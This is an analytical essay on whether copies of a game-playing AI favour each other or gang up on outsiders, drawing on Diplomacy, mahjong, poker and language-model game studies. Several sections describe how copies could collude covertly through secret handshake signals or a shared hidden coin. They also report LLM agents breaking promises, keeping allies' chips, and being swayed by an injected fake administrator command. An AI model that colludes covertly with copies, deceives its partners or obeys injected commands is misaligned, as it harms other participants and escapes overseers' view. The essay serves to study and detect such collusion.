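Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, measured how often powers helped each other. They trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate the orders in more than 150,000 games between people. They then trained a second version further by self-play, with the same network in all seven seats. Each power's reward depended on its own gains and losses of centres and its own final result, so this was again an own-seat update.

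They counted what share of all support orders went to another power's unit, and how many of those orders were effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them. Multiplying the two gives the share of all supports that made a difference to another power:

| Games | Supports given to another power | Of these, effective | Effective foreign supports, as a share of all supports |
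|---|---|---|---|
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| People, public messages | 11.8% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Seven copies of the imitator | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Seven copies after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

In Diplomacy, people who could talk privately helped each other effectively about three times as often as people who couldn't. Self-play made the copies send more support to one another, but they timed or aimed it worse, so effective help fell by about a third. Paquette and colleagues compare this drop to how simple policy-gradient learners fail to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

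*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* reports a similar analysis of other self-play agents, which started from an imitator and repeatedly learned approximate best replies to their own earlier policies. It measures foreign support as a share of all actions and counts a support as successful if the other power made the matching move. Its agents supported other powers' defences much less often than the imitator did, but supported their attacks much more often. A version trained by the same kind of policy-gradient method as DipNet gave fewer supports of both kinds, and a larger share of them succeeded. This higher success rate seems to contradict Paquette and colleagues, but a support can count as successful here without affecting the result.

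The same analysis also measured peace, counting two powers as in conflict on a turn if either moved into the other's territory or successfully helped another power do so. Among pairs close enough to fight, the best-reply agents were at peace less often than the imitator. But conflict on one turn predicted conflict on the next about as well as it did for the imitator, so pairs of copies still had lasting peaceful or hostile relations. The policy-gradient version was at peace less often, and its relations also changed more from turn to turn.

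The self-play copies fought each other more than the imitators did, and in DipNet's case they gave each other less useful help, so these results don't suggest that self-play makes copies generally kinder to each other. Every seat in these games held a copy, so the counts can't show whether copies would treat an outsider worse than they treat each other.

### One imitator among six self-play copies

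Matches between the two versions of DipNet bear more directly on that question. One self-play DipNet won 14.0% of 1,000 games against six imitators, while one imitator won only 6.2% of another 1,000 games against six self-play copies. However, the self-play version was not obviously the better player, since the two had similar ratings (27.4 for self-play and 28.1 for the imitator) when Paquette and colleagues drew each seat's player at random from several programs.

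*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* replayed the pairing with a score that also counts draws. One self-play agent against six imitators scored 15.1%, slightly more than an equal share, while one imitator against six self-play agents scored 8.3%. If self-play had mainly made the agent stronger, it should have scored higher when playing alone against imitators.

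Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) replayed the same match in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. The lone self-play agent scored 18.9% and the lone imitator 6.7%, so a difference in strength could explain more of this result than of the earlier one. They also tested their own imitator, called the blueprint, which they had trained on a smaller set of games between better players. One blueprint scored 7.5% against six self-play DipNets, and one self-play DipNet scored 10.5% against six blueprints. Strength alone can't explain why both lone players scored below 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, so being outnumbered must have hurt each of them.

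Effective support fell during self-play, so the six self-play copies probably didn't hold the outsider down by helping each other's attacks more. Shared habits seem a more likely explanation. The copies expect certain moves from their neighbours, and an outsider who plays differently loses time and units.

The best-reply agents also show how much the starting habits matter. During training, the program chose each new move from a list of candidates. In some versions, half the list came from the original imitator and half from the latest network, and in others the whole list came from the latest network. The two kinds did about equally well against a group of trained agents, but differed a great deal against the imitator DipNet:

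| Source of candidate moves | One against six trained agents | One against six DipNets | One DipNet against six copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest network only | 14.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| Latest network and imitator | 15.5% | 21.4% | 1.5% |

The first kind was clearly strong, since six copies of it almost always beat a lone DipNet. But one copy among six DipNets did no better than another DipNet would have. The paper suggests that the imitator's candidate moves kept the second kind's play closer to that of the DipNets around it. That fits the shared-habit explanation well, though the experiment didn't isolate it.

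### DORA, trained without human games

Bakhtin and colleagues trained their program, DORA, without any human games. One neural network estimates each power's final score from the board, and another proposes promising orders. On each turn, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders, judging each power's choices by its own expected score. It then plays that equilibrium and trains both networks towards it.

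In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. So self-play without human data could handle Diplomacy's enormous number of possible orders. The seven-player game went very differently. In the table, the lone agent plays against six copies of its opponent, and then the roles are reversed:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent alone | Second agent alone |
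|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

SearchBot, by Gray and colleagues, starts from their blueprint and searches for an equilibrium on each turn, assuming that everyone will play like the blueprint afterwards. The human-started agent used much the same training method as DORA, but it began with networks trained on human games and kept taking its proposed orders from them.

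The results in the first two rows look like differences in strength, because the same agent wins in both directions. DORA was also clearly stronger than DipNet. But in the last three rows, both lone agents score below an equal share.

The last row is the hardest to explain by strength. The two DORAs differed only in their random starting points, and each lost badly when it played alone against six copies of the other. If one were stronger, it should have scored at least 14.3%. The standard errors are at most one percentage point, so chance can't explain the gap either.

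The outsider loses heavily, but each copy gains little. When the outsider gets 3.2%, the six copies average about 16.1% each, less than two points above an equal share. Even if they shut the outsider out, each would average only 16.7%. A developer who measured only how well a copy does alongside other copies would hardly notice the effect, even though the outsider loses three quarters of its equal share.

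Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs may settle on different equilibria, and the matching of support orders shows how that could happen. But the scores don't show what the six copies did to the outsider. The copies may simply have attacked and defended in ways that suited each other, or they may have turned on the outsider together.

The second possibility doesn't require the copies to recognize each other. The network isn't told who controls each power, but in this family of programs it sees the previous turn's orders, and during training each player occasionally picks a random order from its candidates. Copies could therefore learn to attack a power that behaves strangely. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* describes a hypothetical extreme in which all agents play moves fixed in advance and unite against anyone who deviates. A newcomer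 could find such a group nearly impossible to beat even if its members weren't good at the game.

To tell whether the outsider loses because its habits don't match the copies' or because the copies target it, a researcher would need to record the orders in games with six copies and one outsider. If the copies attack the outsider no more often than they would attack another copy in the same seat, mismatched habits explain the loss. If they leave each other alone and converge on the outsider, they are targeting it, and a small change in its opening moves might be enough to stop them.

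### What happens when the outsider knows the copies' habits

An outsider who knows how the copies play can do very well against them. Gray and colleagues built a program, BRBot, that assumes every other power will play like the blueprint and picks the orders with the highest expected score against it. One BRBot scored 69.3% against six blueprints, while one SearchBot scored 52.7%. SearchBot did better when the two played each other. One SearchBot scored 17.2% against six BRBots, and one BRBot scored 11.1% against six SearchBots.

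DeepMind's best-reply agents could also be exploited. Programs that searched for good replies to one of these agents scored as much as 48% against six copies of it. So six copies don't automatically prevent an outsider from exploiting them. Ge and colleagues' result would lead one to expect this, because the opponents all use the same strategy and don't adapt.

Gray and colleagues invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, to play repeatedly against six copies of one program. They played 35 games against each program, with average scores of 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. They won two of the SearchBot games outright, both as France, and scored no points in the other 33.

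Six SearchBots could have produced these scores without ganging up on their lone opponent, because SearchBot also does well when it has no copies at the table. In 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy, it averaged 26.6% against human players, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th out of 901 players. Its strength explains most of the results in both settings. The 5.7% is also imprecise, since two wins in 35 games are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 19%, a range that includes the equal share of one in seven.

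SearchBot also had to fit in with the habits of the people around it on the website, whereas against Moore and Fried it only had to fit in with copies of itself. It seems to have fitted in with people partly because it starts from human games. Gray and colleagues also checked that separate runs of its search gave compatible strategies. When they averaged two independently computed strategies for the same position, the result was about as close to an equilibrium as either strategy alone. Both runs used the same blueprint, though, so this doesn't show that programs with different blueprints would be compatible.

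### Ganging up on the leader

When one power in Diplomacy gets close to 18 centres, the others all stand to gain by stopping it, because they get nothing if it wins but share the point if they force a draw. Experienced players often cooperate this way, and 60.1% of the human games in Paquette and colleagues' collection ended in a draw. But each trailing player would rather let the others do the blocking while it picks up centres elsewhere.

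Gray and colleagues noticed that when one power in Diplomacy was clearly about to win unless the others worked together, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the powers it needed as allies. They give several possible reasons. SearchBot considers only a limited list of orders each turn, and in some positions they confirmed that nothing on the list would prevent the loss. It also had fewer human games to learn from in the late stages. And it sees only the current board and the latest orders, so it may not predict how other players will respond after an attack.

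Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, saw a similar lack of patience earlier in one game. SearchBot, playing Italy, attacked Austria, gave up, then attacked again in the same way, while France grew strong enough to threaten to win. This is one expert's view of one game, but it makes a deliberate alliance look less likely, since SearchBot could fail to cooperate even when its own score depended on it.

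An agent that targets the leader can also be hard to tell apart from one that is helping a copy. Suppose two copies and five other players are late in a game, and one copy attacks the leader, who is not a copy. The attack helps the other copy, but it helps every other trailing player too. To find favouritism, a tester would have to compare that game with games in which a copy leads and see whether the other copy attacks just as hard.

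### Keeping agents close to human play

After DORA, Diplomacy researchers returned to human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) builds on a method that penalizes agents for departing from a model that imitates human play. Agents using this penalty predicted human moves at least as accurately as that model and played much better.

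The penalty bears directly on kingmaking and conventions because of what it does to ties. Write u(a) for the expected payoff of action a, τ(a) for the probability that the human imitator gives it, and λ for the size of the penalty. The agent chooses its own probabilities π(a) to make

Σ π(a) u(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

as large as possible, and the solution is

π(a) proportional to τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ)

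If two actions have the same payoff, the exponential factors are equal and the agent keeps the human proportions. For example, if people in some position support one neighbour 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the two choices have equal payoffs, the agent does the same. If the rarer choice is worth 0.02 more and λ is 0.1, the ratio only falls from 9 to about 7.4, and the agent still makes the common choice 88% of the time.

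So the human data settles choices that an agent's own payoff leaves open, and all agents trained this way settle them in roughly the same direction. An outsider who plays like a person will be used to the same habits, which should remove much of the disadvantage that DORA's opponents suffered. But the agents still aren't neutral, because if people tend to gang up on a certain power, the agents will inherit that tendency. A player with an unusual style would still be an outsider to both people and agents.

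Cicero, a program Meta presented in 2022 to play Diplomacy with private messages, also used such a penalty. It played 40 online games against people and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. It was the only program among six human players and had no copy to favour, so its success is evidence only about playing with people. Researchers have since had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy, where a copy could recognise another by what it writes.

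### Mahjong and playing for rank

A game of Japanese four-player mahjong lasts several rounds, and what usually matters at the end is the order in which the players finish. Suphx, a program that Microsoft researchers presented in 2020, reached a higher rating than 99.99% of the ranked human players on the Japanese website Tenhou. Its designers used a second network to predict the game's final result from the rounds so far, and in training they credited each round with the change in that prediction rather than simply the points won.

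In mahjong, a player can benefit from losing a round. Suppose player A leads comfortably before the last round, and D is far behind in last place. A can end the game by letting D win a low-scoring hand, which gives up a few points but secures first place. If only final rank matters, this is good play for A, but someone who saw only that round might think A was helping D.

Rank scoring also allows what Duncan calls princemaking. Once A is certain to finish first, it can sometimes choose which of the others wins the last hand, and so who finishes second. If each seat's update depends only on its own rank, A has no reason to prefer one of them, and a policy playing all four seats could make the choice by habit.

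Suphx earned its rating among human players, with no second copy at the table, so the rating is evidence of strength but doesn't show how often copies would favour each other. Testing for favouritism would require games with two copies of Suphx and two people, scored by the ranks of all four players.

### Small free-for-all games

Multiplayer AlphaZero (Nick Petosa and Tucker Balch, 2019) adapted a self-play method for two-player board games to games with more players. The original method predicts a single value for each position, while the multiplayer version predicts a separate value for each player. Its search is close to max-n with a learned estimate of how the game will end.

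One of its test games was a three-player form of tic-tac-toe, in which Shmakov and colleagues point to kingmaking. The game is a simple example of how copies could benefit from a shared habit. Suppose X threatens to complete a line, and Y and Z both move before X's next turn. One of them has to block. If Y knows that Z will block, Y can ignore the threat and build its own line.

In self-play, the value network learns from games in which Z always has the same habits as Y. If copies in Z's position reliably block, the network will learn that Y can safely leave the job to Z. But if an outsider takes Z's seat and expects Y to block, both may leave the line open, in which case X wins and Y loses along with Z.

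The result can also depend on how a player breaks a tie, as in Sturtevant and Bowling's small tree. If Z can't win and only decides whether X or Y does, a value network trained on copies will predict whichever choice the copies happened to learn. Y may then take a risk that works only if Z makes the same choice.

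## Whether copies can recognise each other, and what language models do

Neither Pluribus nor the Diplomacy agents had any information about which of their opponents were copies. To form an alliance on purpose, copies would have to recognise each other, coordinate, and benefit from the alliance. Whether they benefit depends on who the other players are.

### When recognition pays

If every seat always holds a copy, a rule such as "help the players you recognise" applies equally to all the other seats, and with random seating each copy still averages an equal share of the total payoff. Training also never tests how the policy would treat a player that isn't a copy.

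At a mixed table recognition can pay. In the naming game, two players who name each other gain ½ each and the third loses 1. Suppose copies A and B sit with an outsider who names one of them at random, and each copy can see which player is the other copy. Let s be the probability that B names A. A's average payoff is then

- if A names B: ½s − ½(1 − s) = s − ½
- if A names the outsider: ¼ − ½(1 − s) = ½s − ¼

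In both lines the term ½(1 − s) is the chance that B and the outsider name each other and leave A out. Naming B is better for A than naming the outsider by ½(s − ½), so favouring the other copy helps A only if B already favours A more than half the time. With own-seat updates, copies that start out naming each other slightly more than half the time learn to do so every time. If they start slightly below half, both learn to name the outsider, who then gains ½ per round while they lose ¼ each.

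A joint update has no such threshold. If both copies name each other with probability q, their total payoff is

q² + ½q − ½

which is −½ at q = 0, zero at q = ½ and 1 at q = 1. It rises all the way, so joint updates always end in an alliance. If only a small share of training games are mixed, the incentive shrinks in proportion, and with none it disappears.

### An opening move as a secret handshake

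Few games label the players, so a copy would have to recognise another copy by its play. Robson, in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990), showed how an opening signal could do this. He considered games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some with higher payoffs than others. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers can't displace it once everyone uses it. For example, suppose two players get 2 each if both choose X, 1 each if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. In a population that always chooses Y, a newcomer who chooses X gets almost nothing.

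Now let the newcomer send a free signal, and choose X only when the other player sends it too. Against everyone else it chooses Y and gets 1, as they do. If a share e of the population consists of such newcomers, each averages

(1 − e) × 1 + e × 2 = 1 + e

while the others still get 1. The newcomers do better however few they are. This is the secret handshake of the paper's subtitle.

The handshake also works in the naming game. Suppose that before each round every player makes k free yes-or-no moves in public, and copies always make the same sequence. If exactly one other player makes that sequence, a copy names that player. Otherwise it names at random. An outsider who moves at random matches the sequence with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the copies then gain nothing on average. Their average total gain is therefore 1 − 1/2ᵏ per round, which is ½ with one move and about 0.97 with five.

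But an outsider who has watched a few rounds can produce the same sequence. The copies' total then drops to 0, and the outsider stops losing 1 per round. The outsider therefore has a strong reason to imitate the signal, which stops working once somebody does.

How much harm a mimic does depends on what the signal leads other players to do. In Robson's kind of game, a player who sends the signal and then chooses Y gets nothing from the others who sent it, so it gains nothing by cheating. But in Gifting, the chip-giving game, a mimic could accept a chip from a copy after the handshake and give none back. If everyone discarded the rest of their chips, that single chip would win the game.

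Copies could make imitation harder by changing the sequence every round according to a rule they share. Someone who replays old signals would then fail, but anyone with access to the policy could run it and read off the next signal.

Signalling in real games also tends to put the sender at a disadvantage. An odd opening bet in poker loses chips on average, and an odd opening in Diplomacy wastes a turn. When every player is a copy, the signal brings no benefit to offset this loss, so own-seat training would tend to remove it unless the other copies had learned to punish players who didn't send it.

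### What a hidden coin is worth

Two players who know they are allies still have to act together. In the voting game the odd one out loses 1 and the other two get ½ each, so the allies want to agree on a number that the third player doesn't pick. Suppose they choose 1 with probabilities x and y, independently, and let D = x(1 − y) + y(1 − x) be the chance that they disagree. Their total payoff is

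- xy − ½D if the third player picks 0
- (1 − x)(1 − y) − ½D if the third player picks 1

What they can guarantee is the smaller of the two. Writing X = 2x − 1 and Y = 2y − 1, which both lie between −1 and 1, the smaller one works out at

½XY − ¼|X + Y|

If X and Y have opposite signs, XY is negative and so is the whole expression. If they have the same sign, XY is no larger than the smaller of |X| and |Y|, which is no larger than their average, ½|X + Y|, so the expression is at most 0. The allies reach 0 if each flips a fair coin. They can't guarantee more, because they lose as much in the rounds where they disagree as they gain in the others.

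Now let both follow one coin that the third player can't see. They always agree, and whichever number the third player picks, it matches theirs half the time. Their total is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

and the third player loses ½ per round. The allies can't guarantee more, since a third player who flips a coin of its own holds them to ½ when they agree and to −½ when they don't.

Two copies of a program normally draw their random numbers separately, so they don't share such a coin. But they share their parameters, and could use them to turn the round number into a 0 or a 1 in a way that looks random to everyone else. This would work as a hidden coin until an outsider worked out the rule. If the third player were also a copy, it would compute the same number and all three would score 0, so self-play among copies alone gives no reason to develop such a rule.

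### Team-maxmin equilibrium and small poker games

A team-maxmin equilibrium, which von Stengel and Koller study in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997), gives a team the most it can guarantee when its members share one goal but randomise separately. Basilico, Celli and colleagues note in *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium* (2017) that one always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases. The voting game is one of these exceptions, because the allies guarantee themselves 0 whether both always pick 1 or each flips a fair coin.

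Farina, Celli and colleagues, in *Ex ante coordination in team games*, study the other case, in which the members agree on tactics beforehand but can't talk during play. Before each game, the team randomly draws a joint plan that tells every member what to do in every situation. The opponent doesn't see which plan was drawn. The plan can include signals, such as a bet that reveals a member's card to anyone who knows the plan. Their algorithm, fictitious team-play, alternates between finding the team's best reply to the opponent's average play so far and finding the opponent's best reply to the team's average play.

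They ran it on three-player poker, including the four-card Kuhn game that Szafron and colleagues analysed. The table sets the pair's total, in chips per hand, beside what the same two seats earn together in the equilibrium family described earlier, where b is Player 2's betting rate:

| Outsider's seat | Pair's total in that family | Pair's total with a shared lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.021 to 0.031 | 0.041 |
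| Second | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Third | −0.052 to −0.042 | −0.045 |
| Average over seats | 0 | 0.007 |

The lottery can't make the pair worse off than the −0.042 it gets in the third row when b = 0, so the figure of −0.045 must come from stopping the calculation too early, after 1,000 rounds. The average gain of 0.007 chips per hand is therefore rough, and it falls to about 0.004 against an outsider who plays the best reply to these unfinished strategies. Either way, the gain is small, and an outsider in the last seat still comes out ahead.

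Colluding pairs win more in Leduc poker. With a nine-card deck, the pair's total was 0.233, 0.209 and 0.148 chips for the outsider's three possible seats. The guaranteed amounts were again lower, at 0.153, 0.053 and −0.041, or about 0.055 on average.

Finding the best joint plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large game. Solving even the nine-card Leduc game took over an hour and a half at an accuracy of 1% of the payoff range, and more than a day at half a percent. Carrying out a good plan may be much easier. Farina, Celli and colleagues, in *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation*, report that a handful of well-chosen joint plans is often enough to reach the best possible result, so two copies wouldn't need to randomise together over many plans. They would still have to learn the plans, which own-seat training at a table of copies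 doesn't reward.

### Language models and the labels they see

Language models can talk to each other, and a model might recognise its own writing style. Unlike the programs discussed so far, they may also start a game with assumptions about who their opponents are.

*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) compares how models play a repeated public goods game when the prompt tells them they are playing with themselves and when it doesn't. Telling them so raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others. The models seldom mentioned this information in their reasoning, beyond remarks that the players were AIs of similar ability, so it's unclear why it had any effect. The experiment shows that models react to being told they face themselves, but a public goods game isn't constant-sum, so it doesn't show that they would side with a copy against another player.

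*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes closer to that question, because its agents can vote each other out. In one game, twelve agents from four model families could see which family each belonged to, and agents from different families tended to vote against each other. The researchers also gave some agents false labels, and the results suggest that the visible label matters more than the underlying model. One GPT agent whose prompt said it was a Gemma model urged the others to remove an agent from "Gpt's side" so that GPT would have two members left while every other family kept three.

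The same agent had trouble keeping track of the list and put one player in two families. This fits the idea that it was working from the labels in its prompt. If so, two copies with different labels might well vote against each other, and an impostor with the right label could get favours from a copy, just as a mimic could by imitating a handshake.

### Votes that cost the voter nothing

Over 999 games of *Agent Island* with 49 models, jurors (eliminated players) were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider than one from another. The effect varied widely between providers.

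This is the clearest sign of favouritism in any of these games, but it is between models from the same company, not between copies of one model. Two models from one company can differ greatly in size, age and training. Since the game hides the models' names, the jurors must have responded to what the finalists wrote or did. They may have recognised a related model, or they may like the style of argument that their shared training produced, in which case a model from another company that wrote the same way would get the same votes. Having another model rewrite every finalist's speech in neutral prose would help to separate these explanations.

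The prompts also offered no reward for winning, and *Agent Island* warns that models could behave differently when more is at stake. That matters less for jurors than for players still in the game, because a juror's vote wouldn't affect its own payoff even if winning were rewarded. The preference affects the benchmark's ranking, which gives each model a single skill score although its chances depend partly on who is on the jury. *Elimination Game Benchmark* has a similar jury and also lets players talk in private, so two copies there could agree on a target before a vote.

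### Four copies playing So Long Sucker

In So Long Sucker, four players put coloured chips on piles and capture a pile by matching the chip below. A player who runs out of chips must get some from another player or drop out, and the last player left wins. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), self-published on the game's website without peer review, reports on games between language models and between models and people.

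Four copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash played each other 16 times. Against other models, Gemini had often offered to keep an ally's chips in an "alliance bank" and then refused to return them. The copies never mentioned such a bank. They talked about a "rotation", in which everybody takes turns fairly. They used the word 377 times, compared with 12 times in all the games against other models. Each seat won about a quarter of the games.

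The write-up concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects the same in return and exploits players it finds weak. But each of four copies would average a quarter of the wins with or without a rotation. The copies also don't need to recognise each other to agree on a rotation, since players with the same habits will probably make and accept the same proposals. To see whether Gemini favours its copies, a researcher would have to replace one copy with a different model and check whether the other three leave it out of the rotation.

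There are also too few games between different models to learn much about their strength. Gemini won 70% of the longest games, but *SLS-Bench v1*, a table of results on the same site, lists only ten of them. An earlier version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* gave the figure as 90%.

### One person against three copies

People then played 605 complete games against three models each and won 88.4% of them, where an equal share would be 25%. In some games the three opponents were copies of one model:

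| The person's opponents | Games | Person won |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Kimi K2 | 207 | 92.8% |
| Three copies of Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 88.0% |
| Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3, GPT-OSS and Kimi K2 | 226 | 87.6% |
| Kimi K2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 | 90 | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 | 5 | 60.0% |

The write-up takes this to mean that copies coordinate poorly and that mixed teams are harder to beat. But the mixed team that was hardest to beat played only five games, and three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the other two mixed teams. The models also differ in strength, and Kimi K2 won only 3.5% of its games against people, so the table can't separate the effect of using copies from the effect of using Kimi K2.

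It does show that three copies of these models had no effective alliance against a person. The record of captures supports this. When a model captured a pile, it harmed another model 86% of the time and the person 14% of the time. At a full table two of a model's three opponents are models, so random choices would hit the person about a third of the time. The models targeted the person less often than that, perhaps because the person persuaded them to or because they saw one another as the greater threat. The figures combine copies and mixed teams, so they don't show whether copies attacked each other less than different models did.

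### Language models in Diplomacy

In full-press Diplomacy, players can also send each other messages, as Cicero did. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models at this version without special training. The tested model always played France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played the other powers. Each model played 20 games, with three rounds of messages before each set of moves, up to the game year 1925. The earlier matches used the same one-against-six arrangement, as did the tests of *DipLLM* (2025), a language model fine-tuned for Diplomacy without messages.

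Larger models generally scored higher. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, and the lowest of the twelve models listed, which has 12 billion parameters, scored 29.4. So the six copies didn't stop a strong outsider from doing well. The scores can't show whether the six helped each other, because nobody replaced some of them with other models of similar strength. The other powers' opinion of a player usually fell as its army grew, but players tend to treat any leader that way.

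Messages help copies act together only if the models keep their promises. Duffy and colleagues had four models play France in eight games of Diplomacy each, and used two instances of GPT-4o as judges to compare the models' promises with the orders they then gave. The models broke between 10% and 30% of their promises to stay neutral, and between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another power's unit, which is the kind of help a Diplomacy alliance mostly depends on.

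Not all of these failures were betrayals. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were especially error-prone, so a model may have meant to help but written the order wrongly. Either way, two copies that relied on each other's support would often have gone without it.

Another of their experiments shows how copies can share a weakness. They set up a position in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and had copies of Mistral-Small play those powers. The model playing Turkey then had one phase of messages to win some of them over. Lying worked 11% of the time, and inserting a fake administrator's command that told the reader to obey worked 31% of the time. Because the allies were all copies of one model, an outsider who found a trick that worked on one could use it on every other member of the alliance. Mixed teams may be harder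 to divide, though the experiment had no mixed team for comparison.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates a pair of copies. *Agent Island* groups models by provider, the So Long Sucker games seat three or four copies together, and Duffy and colleagues use the six copies as fixed opponents. SPIRAL and GameSmith train language models only on two-player games, so they don't address this either.

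In Diplomacy, the replacement test described earlier would seat two copies of a model with five other players, then swap one copy for an equally strong model from a different developer. Hiding names, assigning powers at random and neutrally rewriting the messages in some games would help to show whether any favour between the copies depended on a label or on style.

The test would need many more games than any of these studies played. A pair's equal share of wins is two in seven, or 28.6%. If the copies won five percentage points more often than the mixed pair, the difference would be twice its standard error only after N games of each kind, where

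√(2 × 0.286 × 0.714 / N) = 0.025

so N is about 650. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of a complete game between small models at about a dollar, so 1,300 games would cost roughly $1,300. With o3, which cost them $250 for 20 games as France alone, the same test would cost at least $16,000.
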